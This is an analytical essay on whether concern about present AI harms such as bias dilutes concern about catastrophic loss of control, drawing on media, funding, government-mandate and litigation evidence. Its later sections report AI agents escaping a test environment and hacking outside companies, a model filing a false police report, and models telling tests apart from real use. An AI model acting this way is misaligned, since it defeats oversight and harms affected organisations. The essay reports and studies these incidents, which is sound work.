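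These figures are approximate. Allaham and colleagues checked a sample and found that the model had put 14.6 per cent of the items in a plainly wrong category. They also could not collect most articles behind paywalls. The published shares combine the whole period, so they do not show whether coverage of discrimination dipped in the summer of 2023. They also count every article equally, although a front-page warning from a famous scientist probably influences a minister more than a dozen short items about chatbots.

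### The effect that dilution requires

None of this directly addresses the fear of dilution, which is that attention to harms such as bias reduces concern about extinction. A commenter on *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* noted that headlines about bias might have this effect even though extinction headlines leave concern about bias intact. Concern about bias rests on familiar events, so it may be harder to reduce than concern about something that has never happened.

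Friedrich's survey of 82 students appears to be the only published experiment that reports a test of whether attention to immediate harms reduces concern about existential risk. It found no reduction, but it was far too small to rule one out. Hoes and Gilardi had a group that read only about immediate harms, and their article plots that group's ratings of existential risk, but the text doesn't estimate the difference from the control group. Their data are public, so another researcher could calculate it.

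Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reported on focus groups held in July and August 2026, in which liberals and conservatives registered their reactions to messages as they heard them. The most successful argument for safety guardrails began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and ended with the possibility of catastrophe. Discussing present harms may therefore draw an audience's attention towards catastrophic risk rather than away from it. But the focus groups had no control group, and the consultancy was looking for a persuasive message, not testing whether one concern displaces another.

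Even if audiences can attend to both kinds of harm, campaigners could still dilute their own message. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about nearby harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. If a campaign takes this advice and it works, the campaign has less and less reason to discuss loss of control. Experiments on audiences would not detect this shift, because it is a change in what campaigners choose to say.

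The commenter on LessWrong describes another possible asymmetry, this one between remedies. Halting the development of the most powerful systems would also give people more time to deal with racist or economically disruptive ones, but someone who thinks bias is the real problem may propose fixing the bias and continuing to build. On this view, attention to catastrophe helps with present harms but not the other way round. The argument depends on a halt being achievable, and many ethics scholars would add that stopping future models does nothing for someone who has just been denied a loan because of an existing one.

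### Researchers, funders and officials

Most of these studies also survey the wrong people, since they use online panels of the public. Public concern is relevant to both worries, but both camps worry mainly about what researchers study, what funders pay for and what officials have time to do. A laboratory manager might replace harder problems with easier ones even if the public stayed just as afraid of extinction.

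There is some evidence about which harms AI researchers prioritize, but almost none about whether attention to one kind reduces attention to the other. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a survey in which AI researchers, in both universities and companies, were far more engaged with near- and medium-term effects on society than with existential risk. This makes it unlikely that talk of extinction has come to dominate the profession, but a single survey cannot show whether researchers' interest has shifted from one kind of harm to the other.

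*From paperclips to bombs* analyses posts over time on LessWrong, where much of the discussion of catastrophic risk takes place, and finds a strong shift towards tangible risks after the release of ChatGPT and a smaller one after GPT-4. Most authors wrote about the whole range of risks, so the forum did not split into camps. This is the nearest thing to a record of catastrophic-risk researchers' attention moving in the direction that dilution predicts. The shift probably happened because dangerous uses of AI had become easier to see, not because ethics scholars had changed anybody's mind.

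### Who has more money

In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) list the grievances that the two camps hold against each other, while stressing that the camps are partly stereotypes. One of the ethics camp's grievances is "resource imbalance", the complaint that the catastrophic-risk side is better organised, recruits more students, places sympathetic people in influential posts and draws money away from pressing harms. People on the catastrophic-risk side sometimes deny that the imbalance exists.

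Recent figures suggest that attention to one kind of harm does reduce attention to the other, at least in philanthropy. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest, reports that the grant adviser Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure, and that the running total on its website rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026. Macroscopic Ventures plans to give $100 million this year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to give $20 million to $40 million. According to Manifund, the largest funder "by far" is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which does not publish all its grants.

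The biggest pledge on the other side is Humanity AI, which ten American foundations announced in October 2025 with a promise of $500 million over five years (Mellon Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, 2025). The money has to cover the arts, work, democracy, education and security, so research on AI ethics will get only part of it. The first round of grants, in May 2026, came to a little over $18 million (Granted AI, *Ten Foundations, $500 Million, One Pooled Fund*). The AI Now Institute and DAIR, two of the best-known critics of AI companies, received $500,000 each (Causeartist, *Humanity AI awards $18M to shape AI for the public good*). By comparison, a single safety nonprofit, FAR.AI, secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026).

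These numbers can't be added up to give a reliable total for each field. FAR.AI's money comes partly from Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so adding funders and recipients together would count that money twice. Lists of grants also leave out the university salaries that support many ethics scholars and the alignment research that companies pay for from their own budgets. Still, the ethics scholars seem to be right that private donors who specialise in AI give more to catastrophic-risk research than to AI ethics.

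An imbalance in funding does not show that catastrophic risk took money from ethics, which would require a donor willing to fund either. The Ford and MacArthur foundations, which have long supported critics of AI companies, do not appear to have switched to funding catastrophic-risk work. Both joined Humanity AI, two years after ten philanthropies had promised more than $200 million for present harms. Funding for both fields has grown along with AI, much as in the growing-pool model. Money for catastrophic-risk work rose quickly while the broad agenda was becoming popular, which is mildly reassuring for people who fear dilution, although it might have risen faster without that agenda.

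### Who tells whom to step back

Häggström concluded that calls to push the other camp out of public attention came overwhelmingly from ethics scholars, though he had expected both camps to be equally keen on this. The catastrophic-risk researchers he talked to almost never objected to the work that ethics scholars did, but they did object to being told to stop talking about extinction.

He says his sympathies are mostly with the safety side, and this could have affected what he noticed. People may also be more polite about ethics scholars in front of a colleague who teaches AI ethics. But other evidence supports his account. The list by Bristow and colleagues includes a complaint about diverted resources from the ethics side but none from the safety side, where people mainly object that critics dismiss catastrophic scenarios and attack their integrity. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that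 ethics researchers wrote most of the papers that confront the other field.

Häggström made his observation in June 2024, and it is now dated. He already knew of occasional hostile remarks from Yudkowsky. Since then, Leicht has argued against building a movement with allies who care about other harms, and *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* claims that ethics concerns are "poisoning the well" for existential risk by making "safety" a dirty word in Washington. These writers rarely ask ethics scholars to stop their research, but they do ask them not to do it under the same name or in the same coalition. An ethics scholar who wants to join a safety panel may see little difference between that and being asked to leave.

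The better-funded side also has less need to complain. Bristow and colleagues record ethics scholars' complaint that the other camp played down their concerns and disregarded their expertise. A donor who thinks labour exploitation is a minor problem can decline to fund research on it without publicly arguing that others should stop discussing it.

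## What happened when public bodies put both agendas under one mandate

Dilution should be easiest to see where one office or law must address every kind of AI harm. Governments created several such offices and laws from 2023 onwards, and most have since narrowed. If breadth weakens work on loss of control, that work should have suffered while the mandates were broad and recovered once politicians narrowed them. Ethics scholars would instead predict that officials would drop discrimination and workers' rights as soon as those subjects became politically risky.

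### An order with room for everybody

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had the widest scope. It required more than fifty federal agencies to take more than a hundred specific actions in eight areas, including security, support for workers, civil rights and privacy, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024). *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) sorts the risks covered by the order into 20 categories and describes one, the displacement or disempowerment of workers, as unique to the order.

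The order also covered loss of control. Developers of the most powerful models, at first those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, had to tell the government about their training and safety tests. The order's definition of such models listed several dangerous abilities, including evading human control through deception.

Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, explains how one document could please people who disagree. Wang calls "safety" a boundary object, something groups can use to cooperate without agreeing on what it means. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the idea in 1989 in a study of a zoology museum in Berkeley, where trappers, amateur naturalists and biologists handled the same animal specimens. Trappers wanted payment, naturalists wanted to preserve a record of Californian wildlife, and the museum's director wanted evidence about evolution. They didn't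 have to agree on what a specimen was for, because the director told collectors exactly what to write down about each animal.

Biden's order worked in much the same way. It never defined "safe", but it gave each agency its own tasks and deadlines. Labour officials could address workplace surveillance while the Commerce Department collected reports on large models, and neither had to accept the other's view of what mattered most.

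The disagreement returned when someone had to judge a particular system. Wang compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which counted discrimination as a safety problem, with SB 1047, a California bill about mass casualties and other very large losses. A model that turned down qualified women for jobs could be safe under SB 1047 and unsafe under the Blueprint. The governor vetoed SB 1047 soon after Wang wrote, so no court had to address the difference.

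A loosely defined term can also let in groups that neither camp invited. Wang points out that American limits on chip exports were mostly about competition with China but became a "safety" measure once people described them as a way to restrict powerful AI. This brought national security officials into the coalition, and they had more political weight than either group of researchers. Their meaning of "safety" became the most influential in the years that followed.

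### The American institute

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting duty for large models ended along with the civil rights provisions. The revocation is the best evidence for the political version of dilution, because Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, partly on the ground that it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. An order covering only large models would have been harder to attack in those terms.

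It might not have survived, though. The platform also said Biden's order hindered innovation, and the reporting duty was among the order's heaviest demands on developers. Trump revoked dozens of Biden's other orders the same day, many of them unrelated to AI.

The US AI Safety Institute, which NIST had set up in response to the order, outlasted it. In practice the institute had been fairly selective within a mandate that Albergotti thought too wide for any single agency. In November 2024 it published a test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, conducted jointly with its British counterpart. The test covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and how well the model's safeguards held up, but not whether the model discriminated. The two institutes ran the same kinds of test on this occasion, although Alondra Nelson had called the British approach narrow and the American one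 broad.

*Wired* reported in March 2025 that the institute's new instructions to its outside partners had removed both "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and asked them to work on reducing "ideological bias". In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its tasks, listed in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), include leading voluntary tests of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list does not mention discrimination, privacy or workers.

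Loss of control doesn't appear by name either, and the word "demonstrable" makes it harder to include. An official can demonstrate that a model writes working malware, but until the summer of 2026, most of the evidence that a model might escape its developer came from staged tests. A cautious official could therefore have decided that loss of control fell outside the centre's remit.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the institute continuing its "core mission" under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. MacKenzie's view seems more accurate on the testing of dangerous capabilities, which continued, but Carvao's fits everything else better.

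The administration also treated the two agendas differently in other official texts from 2025. In its AI Action Plan of July, it told NIST to remove diversity, misinformation and climate change from NIST's framework for managing AI risk, but recommended research on interpretability and on controlling AI systems. In April, Trump had also ordered agencies to stop giving priority to cases of "disparate impact", where a practice harms one group more than another without any proof of intent. The four-fifths rule that auditors applied to Pymetrics is a test for disparate impact. Hardly anyone can prove that a hiring program was intended to discriminate, so the order removed much of the federal pressure on employers who use one.

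The trimmed centre struggled, which suggests that breadth had not been the main obstacle to work on catastrophic risk. By November 2026 it had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, and it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a report from the Associated Press, adds that it had stopped publishing its findings about particular models and that Congress had asked why. The British institute receives about eight times as much money.

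The centre was still communicating with the public on 24 November, when it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's term for AI.) But guidance on how to test models does not replace test results.

Meanwhile, much of the federal work on powerful models had moved out of public view. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the administration briefly considered licensing the models, then settled in June 2026 for voluntary tests of their hacking abilities. The tests are classified, and the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so outsiders cannot catch mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier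 AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the director's dual role. Officials finished the testing framework in August but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

In October the White House planned to bring in three of the centre's senior officials, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics told the Associated Press that this could let politicians soften the centre's findings, while others hoped it would bring prominence and money. An ethics scholar and a catastrophic-risk researcher would both object to a secret test, because neither could use the result to hold a developer responsible.

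### From safety to security in Britain

The British case is easier to interpret because the institute kept its money and much of its staff. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government stressed that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune, 2025).

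The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. But the government had earlier described the institute's work as covering biased outputs and systemic discrimination, so the written mandate shrank. Hogarth's claim seems more accurate about the institute's practice, judging by the tests it published.

Both camps protested. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted critics including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected to the institute's partnership with the Defence Ministry's laboratory, and warned that advanced models could weaken national security because they are vulnerable to attack. From the other side, the Center for AI Policy feared in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) that the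 institute would now look only at misuse and neglect systems that malfunction or resist being shut down. It compared this to worrying only about an aeroplane's pilot and ignoring the safety of the aeroplane.

That last fear has not come true. Ten days after the announcement, a minister told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them (statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2025). The institute later published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether a model could copy itself and keep running without permission. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research with foreign and private partners, but it started nothing comparable on discrimination.

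Kyle's list included fraud and child abuse, which are happening now, so Britain did not simply choose future harms over present ones. Most of the harms on the list involve a criminal. A benefits system that treats one ethnic group worse may involve no crime and no attacker, only officials who bought a bad product and trusted it. The most sociotechnical kind of harm was therefore the easiest to leave out. Loss of control doesn't involve a criminal either, but it stayed on the list, probably because ministers could present it as a threat to the nation.

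### What European law makes compulsory

The EU's AI Act covers both agendas in its definition of "systemic risk". A general-purpose model poses such a risk if its advanced capabilities could do large-scale damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Providers of such models must assess and reduce these risks. Companies can show that they comply by following the code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025.

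The code treats some risks as compulsory. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The code names deception and self-replication among the possible causes of loss of control.

Fundamental rights get weaker protection. A company must consider whether its model creates other systemic risks, including risks to non-discrimination and privacy, and assess any it identifies. For example, a company might find that its model rates job applications with foreign names slightly lower. If it concludes that the effect is too small to be systemic, or comes from how employers use the model, the code does not require a full assessment. The company could not use this reasoning to skip assessing loss of control.

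Early drafts of the code put large-scale discrimination on the compulsory list. The experts who wrote the code moved it off in the third draft, in March 2025, over the objections of civil society groups. One argument for the change is that discrimination usually depends on how people use a model, and the Act has separate rules for AI in hiring, credit and public benefits. Albergotti and Yudkowsky recommended this division of labour.

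It works only if the other rules take effect. They were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, after companies and several governments had complained about the burden. The duties for the most powerful models already applied when it made that proposal. The Commission's AI Office has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about AI agents that hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers those incidents.

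### The summits and their scientific report

Catastrophic risk lost more ground in international diplomacy than anywhere else. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that warned of "catastrophic" harm and of problems in controlling advanced models. It also mentioned fairness, privacy and bias, but the summit was called to discuss the most capable systems. There were early signs that governments' priorities were changing. *AI Safety* (2024) notes that the Global Partnership on AI, another group of governments, soon issued a declaration that was friendlier to innovation and seemed to accept some compromise on safety.

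The Seoul summit of May 2024 gave innovation and inclusivity the same rank as safety. It still gave people who fear catastrophe a concrete result, a promise from 16 companies to set risk thresholds and not to deploy any model whose risk they could not keep below them.

The February 2025 summit in Paris was called the AI Action Summit. Its statement covered access to AI, jobs, the environment and development. The signatories commended the earlier summits' work on safety but added little to it. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Britain said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The American vice president, J. D. Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. At the Delhi summit a year later, one of the seven working groups dealt with safe and trusted AI.

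The agenda grew and the share devoted to loss of control fell, as people worried about dilution would expect. But most of the added material was about investment and access to technology, and the hosts had their own reasons for wanting it. France was trying to attract data centres and had a national champion, the AI developer Mistral. India wanted computing power for poorer countries. Ethics scholars got some welcome sentences about inclusion and the environment, but no government accepted a duty to anyone harmed by an AI system.

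Loss of control fared better in the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley and Yoshua Bengio chairs. The first full edition, of January 2025, had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The second, of February 2026, concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and has no section on any of those four. It still covers loss of control, and reports that models now more often distinguish between a test and real use. It also still covers job losses and has a new section on human autonomy, so the editors did not remove social questions in general. The narrower scope was partly meant to avoid duplicating other work, including that of a new United Nations scientific panel.

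### Which agenda lost more

| Body | Loss of control | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Reporting duty ended in January 2025 | Civil rights provisions ended the same day; a later order discouraged disparate-impact cases |
| US institute, now CAISSI | Tests of dangerous capabilities continued; reports on models stopped by August 2026 | Little sign of testing under the broad mandate; missing from the 2025 task list |
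| UK institute | Continued, with a new alignment fund | Out of scope since February 2025 |
| EU code of practice | Every signatory must assess it | The company decides whether the risk is systemic |
| International AI Safety Report | A section in both editions | A section in 2025, none in 2026 |
| Summits | Central at Bletchley, marginal by Paris | Mentioned in declarations, with few specific duties |

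Governments cut work on discrimination further than work on loss of control in four of the six cases. In the case of the executive order, both ended at the same time, and work on discrimination then suffered another setback. The summits were the only case in which loss of control clearly lost the more prominent position, and ethics was not the main beneficiary.

The joint test of November 2024 is also evidence against dilution of effort. If a broad mandate had drawn the American institute's staff towards bias and privacy, its tests should have looked different from Britain's. This is only one comparison, though, and a small office might have tested for loss of control more thoroughly if it had no other work.

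Three other explanations make it hard to credit or blame the mandates. The most obvious is a change of government. Trump's return explains much of what happened in Washington, regardless of the institute's scope. A change of government explains less in London, where Labour dropped bias as a subject of the institute's work even though the party is not usually hostile to anti-discrimination law. But Labour wanted good relations with the new American administration, and Kyle announced the change three days after Vance's speech in Paris.

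Industry lobbying could also have shaped which subjects survived. A voluntary test for bioweapons takes a developer some staff time and may help it win government contracts, whereas rules on discrimination expose it and its customers to lawsuits. Companies therefore had a reason to defend the first subject but not the other. However, OpenAI asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, so companies did not always want weak institutions.

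Advances in AI itself would also have drawn officials' attention to loss of control under almost any mandate. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) lists disclosures in the summer of 2026 that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had hacked outside organisations during testing. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed its testing framework a few weeks after rogue agents breached companies. By the autumn, safety dominated discussion in the US administration, which had earlier removed the word from its institute's name.

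These cases don't isolate the effect of a broad mandate, because no government ran a narrow institute and a broad one at the same time with the same funding and politics. They do make one version of the dilution worry unlikely, that ethics takes over a shared institution and catastrophic-risk research declines, because when politicians wanted to cut something, work on discrimination was usually easier to cut.

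### A lawsuit in place of an institution

Some campaigners have stopped waiting for a government office to act and have gone to court together. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They want a judge to stop the companies from developing more advanced models.

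The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) has four plaintiffs from different parts of the debate. Besides the fund, they are Public Citizen, a consumer organisation; the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online; and the Alliance for Secure AI, which warns about advanced systems.

The plaintiffs rely on a California consumer law that bans unlawful and unfair business practices. It lets a court order a company to stop a practice, so they don't have to wait for Congress to pass an AI law. But they must have lost money or property themselves. Presumably to meet this requirement, they say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). California's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors'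 association in 2023.

The complaint first cites an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents left their test environment and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI found out only days later. The complaint also cites a false report that an Anthropic model submitted to the Philadelphia police. It then quotes the companies' leaders, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. Finally, it cites Anthropic's share prospectus, in which the company warned that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

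Critics of AI companies have often dismissed executives' warnings about the dangers of AI as hype. Here, consumer and child-safety groups are treating those warnings as admissions, which is a forceful way to hold companies to their own words. This could backfire if executives start saying less about the dangers.

Bot Mutiny lists the five practices that the alliance's complaint calls unlawful: AI that improves itself, the pursuit of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and the release of systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape control. Discrimination and labour exploitation are not among them, although the alliance includes groups concerned with present harms. The suit is good evidence that these groups will campaign against loss of control, but little evidence that groups concerned with loss of control will campaign against present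 harms in return.

State governments have combined the subjects more fully. In October, eight states sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT had coached users, some of them teenagers, to harm themselves or others. They asked for financial penalties and an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure they share human values. In September, Florida's suit accusing OpenAI of harming children led to a request that the company develop no new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal quotes OpenAI's spokesperson as saying afterwards that the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The July hacking incident may have been the real reason for the pause, but a case about children at least gave a court the chance to consider control of future systems.

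The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* explains the July attack in sociotechnical terms. It rejects "science fiction fantasies" about rogue machines and blames OpenAI's decision to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the complaint, the agents escaped because people had removed safeguards and missed warnings for weeks. A catastrophic-risk researcher would add that the models' own behaviour also needs explaining, since better supervision may not contain a more capable system. OpenAI could lose the case without that question being settled.
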